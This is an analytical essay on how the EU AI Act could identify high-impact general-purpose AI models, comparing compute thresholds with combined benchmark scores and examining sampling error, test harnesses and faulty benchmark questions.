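Developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued for two years after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, compute needs would have halved three times, and a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations using about 1.25 × 10^24.

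That figure is very uncertain. The study put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, which gives a figure between about 4 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. The study also measured how well models predict text, and skill at something like cyberattacks may not improve at the same rate. If the line were meant to catch a fixed level of capability, it would be three times too high within two years even at the slowest rate in the study's range.

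In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. One of her examples is that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. By the estimates in the table, Llama 3 8B was trained with about a fifth of the compute.

This example is weaker evidence against relying on compute than it looks, because the models came out in different years. It shows that the capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute changes over time. It doesn't show that compute is a poor guide to which of this year's models are the strongest, which is the comparison the Act's definition requires. DeepSeek-V3 is stronger evidence because its developer reported results comparable to those of leading models of the same period, with training compute estimated at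 a third of the threshold. One of the studies in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining benchmark scores to identify models with high-impact capabilities more directly.

Distillation makes the count harder to interpret. Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of worked solutions, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so writing the solutions requires about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model requires about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

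Recital 111 would include the computation used to generate the solutions, but it doesn't mention the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model. If the small model inherited a dangerous skill, the law would count only a small part of the computation behind that skill. Distilled models don't inherit everything, though. Those in the ADeLe study were poor at knowledge, so they might be of limited help with tasks that require many specialist facts. New York's 2025 bill dealt with the problem by explicitly covering expensive distilled models, although the small model in this example would probably have been too cheap to qualify.

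Training compute also excludes the computation people use after training, so it doesn't reflect the results a user can get by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make ten attempts and keeping the best. The hypothetical model that could reliably add 20-digit numbers only when it worked step by step had the same training compute whether or not it was prompted to do so.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that extra reasoning time usually helps large models too, so the models with the most training compute may still be ahead. This supports using training compute to rank models, but not to judge whether a particular model has become dangerous.

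Whether the fixed line at 10^25 should go up or down therefore depends on whether the law is supposed to catch the leading models or the dangerous ones. If the law is aimed at the leaders, the line should rise as the frontier moves on, because otherwise it catches too many models. But more efficient training also lets models that can do serious damage fall below the line, which is a reason to lower it if the law is meant to catch them all. Recital 111 calls for adjustments to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" without specifying a direction. The definition of high-impact capabilities supports raising the line, since it refers to the most advanced models, but the systemic risks the Commission gives as examples, such as help with making biological weapons, don't go away when a better model comes out.

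The current rules are also worse at correcting the more dangerous of the two mistakes, which is missing a strong model. If the compute threshold catches a model that is too weak to matter, the provider has good reason to complain and all the evidence it needs. But the provider of a strong model below the threshold has little reason to volunteer, and may not know that it should. The Commission or the scientific panel would have to notice the model, obtain good test results and decide what they mean without an official score to compare them with.

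## Can benchmark scores be combined into a single legal threshold?

The AI Act specifies no test for deciding whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Two studies in the Joint Research Centre's collection explain how a regulator could construct one from benchmark scores. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) address high-impact capabilities in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, while Burden and colleagues address the earlier question of which models are general-purpose.

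Outside experts wrote both studies, and neither represents the Commission's policy. Hobbhahn and colleagues add that it is outside the scope of their work to judge whether their method would be suitable for legally classifying models.

### A weighted sum of four benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues collected the scores of 33 models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. GPQA-diamond has harder questions, which can take a human expert more than 30 minutes to answer. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest problems in a mathematics set, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

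A plain average of the four would give the most influence to whichever benchmark had the most widely spread scores. The researchers therefore *standardise* the scores first, subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. A score one standard deviation above average then becomes 1 on every benchmark.

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the standardised scores using *principal component analysis*, a method for finding the direction in which data vary most. For example, a plot of people's heights against their arm lengths is a long, thin cloud of points, because tall people tend to have long arms. The *first principal component* is the long axis of this cloud, and a person's position along it is a reasonable measure of overall size. With four benchmarks, the cloud has four dimensions, but the idea is the same. The researchers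 interpret a model's position along the long axis as its "general capabilities".

For each benchmark *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the model's score, *m*ᵢ the average, *s*ᵢ the standard deviation and *v*ᵢ the benchmark's weight in the first component. The model's combined score is

score = Σ *v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/*s*ᵢ.

The averages, spreads and weights are constants once the regulator has calculated them, so the formula simplifies to

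score = 2.60*P* + 3.27*G* + 2.30*L* + 1.98*H* − 5.25.

Here *P* is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, *G* on GPQA-diamond, *L* on MATH-level-5 and *H* on HumanEval. The scores are fractions, so 73.5% is 0.735. A model with average results on all four benchmarks would get a combined score of about 0, and a weaker one would get a negative score.

The regulator then picks a *reference model*, an existing model whose score becomes the threshold for all the others. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an arbitrary example. It got 73.5% on MMLU-Pro, 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, 47.6% on MATH-level-5 and 90.2% on HumanEval, so its combined score is

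2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98.

With unrounded weights, the result is 0.99, the threshold used in the study. Nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o itself. A provider that had the four test results could check its own model against this threshold with a pocket calculator.

### Where the weights come from

The four benchmarks have almost equal weights when their scores are standardised, each between 23% and 26% of the total. The weights are less equal in the formula itself, which uses unstandardised scores. An extra percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.033 to the combined score, compared with 0.020 for HumanEval.

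The difference comes from the spread of the scores. The published weights imply standard deviations of about 15 percentage points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval. A one-point lead is therefore more unusual on GPQA-diamond and counts for more in the formula.

This makes the weights depend on which models are in the table. The table includes Llama 2 13B, an old Meta model that scored 0% on MMLU-Pro, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval. Random guessing would get about 10% on MMLU-Pro, so the model presumably failed to give answers in the required format. Near-zero scores like these increase the spread on HumanEval, which reduces how much each HumanEval point adds to every other model's combined score.

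The smaller Llama 2 7B has the opposite problem. The table lists its score on MATH-level-5 as 73.3%, far above GPT-4o's, which is hard to believe of a model that gets 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates, and this may be one of them. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say a real version would need much more rigour. They also say it has many known failures. For example, DeepSeek-R1's score is very low because the model kept running out of tokens before it answered.

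### Cheap tests first

Running every benchmark on a clearly weak model would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages, with percentages that they describe as illustrative:

1. A model that gets less than 65% on MMLU-Pro does not count as having high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The remaining models take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and need at least 40% and 45% respectively.
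3. The models that are still left take the other benchmarks, and the tester calculates the combined score.

In the study's table, 19 of the 33 models would stop at the first stage. Another three would stop at the second, assuming that falling short on either benchmark is enough to stop a model. Of the 11 models left, nine reach GPT-4o's combined score. The stages would therefore let providers skip the expensive tests for two thirds of the models without changing any model's outcome.

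That won't always be true. Suppose a model matched OpenAI's o1-mini on the other three benchmarks but got only 64% on MMLU-Pro. Its combined score would be about 2.25, well above the threshold, but the first stage would have excluded it. So besides saving money, the stages add a minimum for individual scores to what is otherwise an average. A regulator might want that, since a model with a serious gap in its knowledge is arguably not among the most advanced.

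The full proposal differs most from the worked example in its third stage. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding at least one test of *agentic* capability, meaning the ability to carry out a task over many steps with tools. Their candidates are 50 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering. The four-benchmark formula includes neither, so a model could get much better at working on its own without its score rising.

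They also specify how to run the tests. On the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model reasons step by step without worked examples, and the tester averages three runs on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which needs only one. For the agentic tests, they ask for basic tools rather than the best available ones, because the aim is to compare models rather than to find the most that each can do. This is sensible if better tools would help every model about equally, but the ranking could be wrong if they would help some models much more than others.

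### How much of the data fits on one axis

The first principal component explains 69% of the variance in the standardised scores, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, each component would explain about 25%, so the scores share a strong common pattern. But the combined score leaves out the remaining 31% of the variation between models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues took the method from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which three components explained 97% of the variance. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' analysis, three components explain 93%, which is less impressive than it sounds. Four benchmarks produce only four components, and any three would be expected to explain about 75% of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common.

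The researchers also tested how much the ranking changes when the data change. They measured this with *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings of the same models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Since 33 models form 528 pairs, a tau of 0.91 means that the two rankings order about 23 pairs differently.

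| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two of the four benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed before calculating the weights | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed before calculating the weights | 0.81 |

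The study gives two values for random errors of 10 points, 0.72 and 0.82. Only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs, so it is probably correct.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, although they call the analysis preliminary. This seems fair for a rough ranking. The robustness is also expected, because when four sets of scores rise and fall together, almost any set of positive weights produces a similar order. A plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o.

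For a legal threshold, however, a change in ranking matters only if it moves a model across the line. If the line falls between the 9th and 10th models, Kendall's tau counts a swap between those two the same as a swap between the 25th and 26th, which has no legal effect. A better test would report how many models crossed the line each time the basket of benchmarks changed. The existing tests also only removed benchmarks such as HumanEval, so they can't show what would happen if a different kind, such as a test of hacking, were added.

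### Where the score and the compute threshold disagree

Two models in the table get opposite results from the two methods. The compute figures are the earlier estimates from DeepSeek's and Meta's published data.

| Model | Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Combined score | Over GPT-4o's 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | about 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

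Meta used more than ten times as much compute for Llama as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, but Llama got the lower score. Replacing GPT-4o with a higher-scoring reference model would exclude both models, and a lower-scoring one would include both, but no threshold on this scale could include Llama and exclude DeepSeek-V3, as the compute threshold does.

These results are not enough to conclude that the combined score is right and compute is wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was much better than Llama 3.1 405B at hard science questions and competition mathematics, leading by 19.2 percentage points on GPQA-diamond and 21.0 on MATH-level-5. These two benchmarks account for about 85% of the difference in combined scores. Its lead was only 3.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.5 on HumanEval. On broad academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B practically tied with GPT-4o, at 73.2% against 73.5%.

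Still, the legal definition refers to capabilities, so a score based on capabilities fits it better than a count of arithmetic operations does. A provider in Meta's position could use a result like this to argue that its model trails the leaders. A regulator could cite DeepSeek-V3's score as a reason to examine a model that the compute threshold misses. Both could do so without treating a score such as 1.83 as a measurement of a definite quantity, like a person's height.

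### Which models are general-purpose at all?

The question of systemic risk arises only for general-purpose models. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) lists a 2022 proposal to identify general-purpose systems by counting tasks. A system would have had to handle a range of tasks, for example at least ten, from an official EU test suite. It is hard to decide what counts as a distinct task. Translating from French and translating from Spanish could count as one task or two, and if they count as two, a provider could reach ten very quickly.

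Burden and colleagues use broad domains of ability instead. They start from a list of 14 and keep the four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, which includes picking out relevant information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

ADeLe gives each model an ability level in each domain. The ADeLe paper argues against averaging accuracy across benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how easy it is to guess the answers. Hobbhahn and colleagues do something close to this averaging, although they standardise the scores, which removes some of the problem.

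Four ability levels still have to become one answer, and Burden and colleagues compare three kinds of mean. The *arithmetic mean* is the ordinary average. The *geometric mean* multiplies the four levels and takes the fourth root. The *harmonic mean* divides 4 by the sum of 1/level for each domain. For a model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1, they come out as follows:

- arithmetic: (5 + 5 + 5 + 1)/4 = 4.0
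- geometric: (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 3.3
- harmonic: 4/(1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5

The harmonic mean penalises a single weak domain most heavily, so it suits a regulator who thinks a general-purpose model shouldn't have any serious gaps.

The choice of mean made almost no difference for the 15 models in the study. Each had a fairly even profile, so its three means were never more than 0.14 apart. At every cut-off in the table, the same models would count as general-purpose whichever mean was used.

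| Cut-off | Models at or above it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 | o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.2 90B, and DeepSeek's distilled models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters |
| 3.5 | 8 | The same eight |
| 4.0 | 4 | o1, o1-mini, and the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters |
| 4.5 | 1 | o1 |

Burden and colleagues point out that the cut-off matters much more than the kind of mean. They decline to recommend a specific cut-off, but they write that 4.0 fits regulators' expectations well and captures the models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o.

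GPT-4o falls below a cut-off of 4.0 on the averages in the paper's own table. Its arithmetic mean is 3.90, and its other two means are lower. The paper cites a chart of the outcomes to support its claim that GPT-4o meets the cut-off, but the chart contradicts the published averages. Rounding 3.90 up to 4 would remove the contradiction, but it would also show how small a difference in score separates the two outcomes.

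Meanwhile, the distilled model with 14 billion parameters qualifies with a score of 4.13. One of the four domains is reasoning, where the distilled models are strong, but there is no separate domain for knowledge, where they are weak. Someone choosing a general assistant would almost certainly have preferred GPT-4o.

A bigger legal problem is that a cut-off this high conflicts with Recital 98 of the AI Act, which Burden and colleagues quote. The recital states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the usual way, should count as displaying significant generality. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a mean of 2.30 and would fail at every cut-off in the table. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of its time, has a mean of 3.73 and would fail at 4.0. It would then be exempt from the duties for general-purpose models and also from the systemic-risk rules, which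 apply only to general-purpose models, even though it was trained with almost four times the compute threshold for systemic risk.

### Counting passes instead of averaging

Burden and colleagues' alternative is to set a pass mark in each domain and require a certain number of passes. They suggest three out of four might be reasonable, since even the best models have occasional blind spots.

Two invented models show how this differs from an average, with the line at 4.0 in both cases.

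| Ability levels | Average of at least 4.0 | Passes in all four domains | Passes in at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.4 | Yes (4.2) | No | Yes |
| 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 2.0 | No (3.6) | No | Yes |

Requiring a pass in every domain excludes both models, although the first fails only one, and narrowly. The three-out-of-four rule admits both, and would admit the second even if its weakest level were 0. The average distinguishes between them, but does so by letting strength in one domain offset weakness in another.

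Burden and colleagues found that when models had similar abilities, changing the required number of passes by one could alter the status of several models at once. The result also depends on how the domains are divided. The study splits language into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative, which gives six abilities from four domains. A regulator that counted passes on all six would count language and reasoning twice each.

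### A single scale already in use

Epoch AI publishes and updates the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No legal duty depends on the index, but it solves a practical problem with the weighted sum, which requires every model to take every test.

Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Under the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

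expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is the same S-shaped curve as in ADeLe, applied to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

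For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should therefore get about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If one company had reported only the first result and another only the second, the index would still place their models at about the same level. (In reality one result isn't enough. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.)

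This makes it possible to compare old and new models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found a steady increase in capability over time, even though the calculation didn't use release dates or compute. A regulator could also retire a benchmark that had become too easy without starting a new scale.

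Other data produce a similar order. *Messier* (2026) applied a simpler statistical model of the same kind to its own collection of test results and compared the ranking of 74 AI models with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is strong for most scientific purposes, but if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the two rankings would order about one pair of AI models in six differently. Many of those pairs would presumably be models of similar strength.

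The estimates are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, one edition of the index placed Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI also notes that a model's score may shift slightly when other models' results are added, because the program recalculates all the scores together. If a model's legal status depended on the live index, it could change without anyone retesting the model, so a regulator would need to freeze an edition.

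The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the distances on such a scale come from the assumptions of the statistical model, as with IQ scores. A step from 130 to 140 may not be the same increase in capability as a step from 140 to 150. This matters less for a fixed threshold than for a chart of progress, because a threshold only requires ranking models in the right order. But it would matter if the law covered every model within a certain distance of the leader. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index cannot show whether 8 points is close enough to "match" the most advanced models.

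A regulator may be bothered that Google DeepMind, whose models would be subject to any such threshold, funded the paper and worked on it with Epoch AI. Epoch AI states that the index is its own independent product. It also publishes the code, so anyone can check the calculations.

### Why the scores move together

A single scale is useful only to the extent that models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others. The correlation is fairly strong. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. However, Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when the models come from very different years, much as vocabulary and running speed correlate among children of different ages.

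Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first principal component of the data behind the index explained about half of the variance. The second was only borderline significant but easy to recognise, with Anthropic's Claude models at one end and OpenAI's GPT models at the other. Models at the Claude end were relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics.

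Two models with the same index value might differ in how well they can act on their own, and that difference is rather important for judging systemic risk. The AI Act's criteria for designating a model mention autonomy but not mathematics.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common pattern. One deep ability may improve performance at everything, or many separate abilities may happen to improve together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, though the second component is slight evidence for separate abilities.

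A general score works better as a legal threshold if there is one deep ability, because a company then can't easily build a model that is excellent at something dangerous and mediocre at everything else. The score will therefore catch most of the dangerous models. If the abilities are separate, the correlation lasts only as long as developers keep working on all of them at once, and a company could train a specialised model that stays below the threshold. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field, and it calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

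Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities, and not simply to how many abilities someone has. The AI Act's "significant generality" is about being able to do a wide range of tasks. A strong first component shows that models which are better at one task tend to be better at others, but not that any of them can do a wide range of tasks.

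### The choices behind the number

Benchmark scores can be measured and the correlations between them calculated, but people choose the benchmarks, their weights, the reference model and the cut-off. The table uses data from Hobbhahn and colleagues to show how much these choices matter. Each row applies a different rule to the same 33 models.

| Rule | Models that reach the line |
|---|---|
| Combined score, with o1-preview as the reference model | 2 |
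| Combined score, with GPT-4o as the reference model | 9 |
| Combined score, with Llama 3.1 405B as the reference model | 13 |
| Plain average of the four benchmarks, GPT-4o's level | 9 |
| MMLU-Pro only, GPT-4o's level | 7 |
| GPQA-diamond only, GPT-4o's level | 13 |
| MATH-level-5 only, GPT-4o's level | 14 |
| HumanEval only, GPT-4o's level | 5 |

Replacing the calculated weights with equal ones makes no difference here, even though the weights are the most mathematical part of the method. Changing the reference model or the basket changes the result a lot. Hobbhahn and colleagues say the enforcement authority should choose the reference model, based on legal, policy and risk considerations. By July 2025 they considered GPT-4o too weak for the role and suggested OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4.

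The combined score also hides differences between the models that reach the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same combined score, at 1.83 and 1.78, but DeepSeek-V3 scores 9.6 percentage points higher on the mathematics problems and Claude scores 5.5 points higher on programming. Under the formula, a model can offset a 10-point drop on GPQA-diamond with about 16.5 extra points on HumanEval. There is no reason to think these two changes have equal and opposite effects on the risk to the public.

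Principal component analysis can't help with this, because it weights each benchmark by how closely its scores follow the others. Suppose the regulator added a test of designing dangerous viruses, and a few specialised models did well on it while most leading models did badly. Because the test measures something the other benchmarks miss, its scores would hardly correlate with theirs, and it would get a weight close to zero.

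Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version in which the authority sets the weights itself, according to how important it considers each benchmark. They present this mainly as easier to understand. It also lets anyone who thinks a dangerous skill has too little weight see who made that decision and argue with them.

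## How reliable is a score that falls close to the threshold?

In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, Mistral Large got a combined score of 0.94 and GPT-4o got 0.99. If a legal threshold fell between these scores, OpenAI would have to evaluate GPT-4o for systemic risks and report serious incidents, while Mistral would have neither duty. The gap is tiny compared with the range of scores across the 33 models, from −3.96 to 3.11. It could easily be due to chance, a faulty answer key, an unsuitable test set-up or questions that don't measure what the regulator intended.

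### A gap of three questions

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. One more correct answer adds 3.27/198, or about 0.0165, to the combined score. The unrounded gap between the two models is 0.051, so Mistral Large fell short of the threshold by the equivalent of about three questions.

With exactly three more right answers, the model would score about 0.9915. That is above a threshold of 0.99 but below GPT-4o's more precise score of 0.993, so the model's legal status would depend on whether the threshold was rounded.

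To see how much luck matters, imagine that the 198 questions come at random from a large pool of similar ones, and that the model gets a share *p* of the pool right. An answer scored 1 or 0 then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the model's score on one set of questions and its score on the whole pool. For a score near 44%,

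standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.44 × 0.56/198) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points.

GPT-4o answered 87 of 198 questions correctly, or 43.9%. In the illustrative staged procedure, a model needs at least 40% to continue, so GPT-4o passes by 3.9 points, just over one standard error. If it could answer 43.9% of the whole question pool correctly, it would still score below 40% on about one in seven sets of 198 questions. The regulator would need about 650 questions for the same margin to equal two standard errors.

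Scores from smaller tests are less reliable. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using 50 tasks to test software repair, to save money. If a model gets half of them right, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

### Does repeating the test help?

Hobbhahn and colleagues specify a *temperature* of 1, a setting at which the model generates words partly at random and so may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. They average three runs on GPQA-diamond to reduce this variation.

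Suppose a model always gets 60 of the 198 questions right, always gets 84 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 54. It will average 87 right answers, like GPT-4o. Averaging three runs lowers the standard error only from 3.5 points to 3.2, because it reduces the variation from the 54 uncertain questions but not the variation from which questions were selected for the test. Another selection might have included only 50 questions the model always gets right.

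The AI Act refers to capabilities, and a capability has to extend to questions that are not on the test. A provider might object that the wider pool of questions is imaginary. If the law fixes the 198 questions, every model faces the same ones, and this model's three-run average would typically vary by only about 1 point. This is a fair defence of the procedure's consistency, but it does not show that the model would do as well on other questions.

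The same uncertainty carries over into the combined score. GPQA-diamond alone contributes a standard error of about 0.115 (3.27 × 0.035). HumanEval, which has only 164 tasks, raises this to about 0.13, and the two larger benchmarks add little. The standard error is therefore more than twice the gap between the scores of Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's score was also partly luck, which makes the comparison less certain. But both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. If the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.5, these effects cancel out, and the standard error of the difference is also 0.13.

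### Running out of tokens

DeepSeek-R1 came 31st of the 33 models, with a combined score of −2.66. It is a reasoning model built from the same base as DeepSeek-V3, which came fifth with 1.83. Training R1 to reason at length made it look far less capable, because the test allowed too few tokens for the reasoning and R1 kept running out.

R1's 7.1% on GPQA-diamond should have raised suspicion, because the questions have four options and random guessing would get about 25%. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, got 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other three benchmarks. The study doesn't explain this result, but it acknowledges that there may be more special cases like R1, and QwQ is an obvious candidate.

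The staged procedure would make such failures harder to spot. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, which is believable for a mediocre model. The first gate is at 65%, so testing would have stopped there and nobody would have seen the 7.1%.

A better procedure can usually prevent a model from getting a zero just because it was still working when it ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model can use up to a million tokens to reason and run code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message. It may still answer too early.

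### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Test conditions can still change a score substantially when nothing has obviously gone wrong. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the game, passes on its moves and controls what the model can remember.

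ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it becomes too long (*compaction*). Each row of the table shows results for a different setting of how much the model reasons.

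| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a regulator set a threshold at 80%, GPT-6 Astra would fall below it in every row of the second column and above it in every row of the third. With the Standard harness, the score also depends heavily on the reasoning setting, and more reasoning doesn't always raise it. The model scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as it did at low effort.

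OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness for a low score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results with Astra support it.

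Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. A regulator could make the same mistake by comparing a new model's score from the latest harness with a reference model's old score.

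According to ARC Prize, Astra's scores under the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

A regulator has reasons to want both a score under common conditions and a score with the Provider Adapter. The definition of high-impact capabilities calls for comparing a model with the most advanced models under common conditions. But under the conditional analysis, a model that succeeds with the Provider Adapter has the capability, and customers can use the same two settings that OpenAI switched on for GPT-5.6 Sol.

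The harness also complicates the legal question, because the Act's thresholds apply to models and a harness is part of the system around the model. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that system components affect performance, but leave open how far a test should include them. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer basic tools in agentic tests, which assumes that better tools help every model about equally. ARC Prize's post gives Provider Adapter results only for Astra, so it can't be used to check that assumption.

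Trying every reasonable set-up would be expensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest $1,000 as a rough limit for running one benchmark. Each of the 12 results in the table cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

### Faulty questions

A model can also lose points for a right answer. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that supplies the 50 software-repair tasks, consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model submits a fix, and a program runs it against tests the model hasn't seen. The benchmark is called "Verified" because in 2024 OpenAI paid software engineers to check the tasks, three engineers per task, and removed those that looked unfair.

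In a later check, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

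OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that its model struggled with, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 138 tasks are faulty, which is at least 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so a model that failed about a fifth of the tasks might have solved nearly all of the fair ones. If 16.4% of the tasks in the 50-task version are also faulty, that is about eight tasks, or 16 points of the score.

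OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but after auditing that one too, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged that 200 of these were broken, while software engineers judged that 249 were. The two counts differ by 49 tasks, or 6.7% of the public tasks.

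Some faults in SWE-bench Pro make tasks too easy. A test may check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. The best models scored 80.3%. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so those models must have passed some of the broken ones. A regulator therefore can't correct for faulty tasks by adding a few points to every model's score.

OpenAI benefits if people blame the benchmark when its models fail. But Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests that flawed questions are widespread. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The final figure in June was 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

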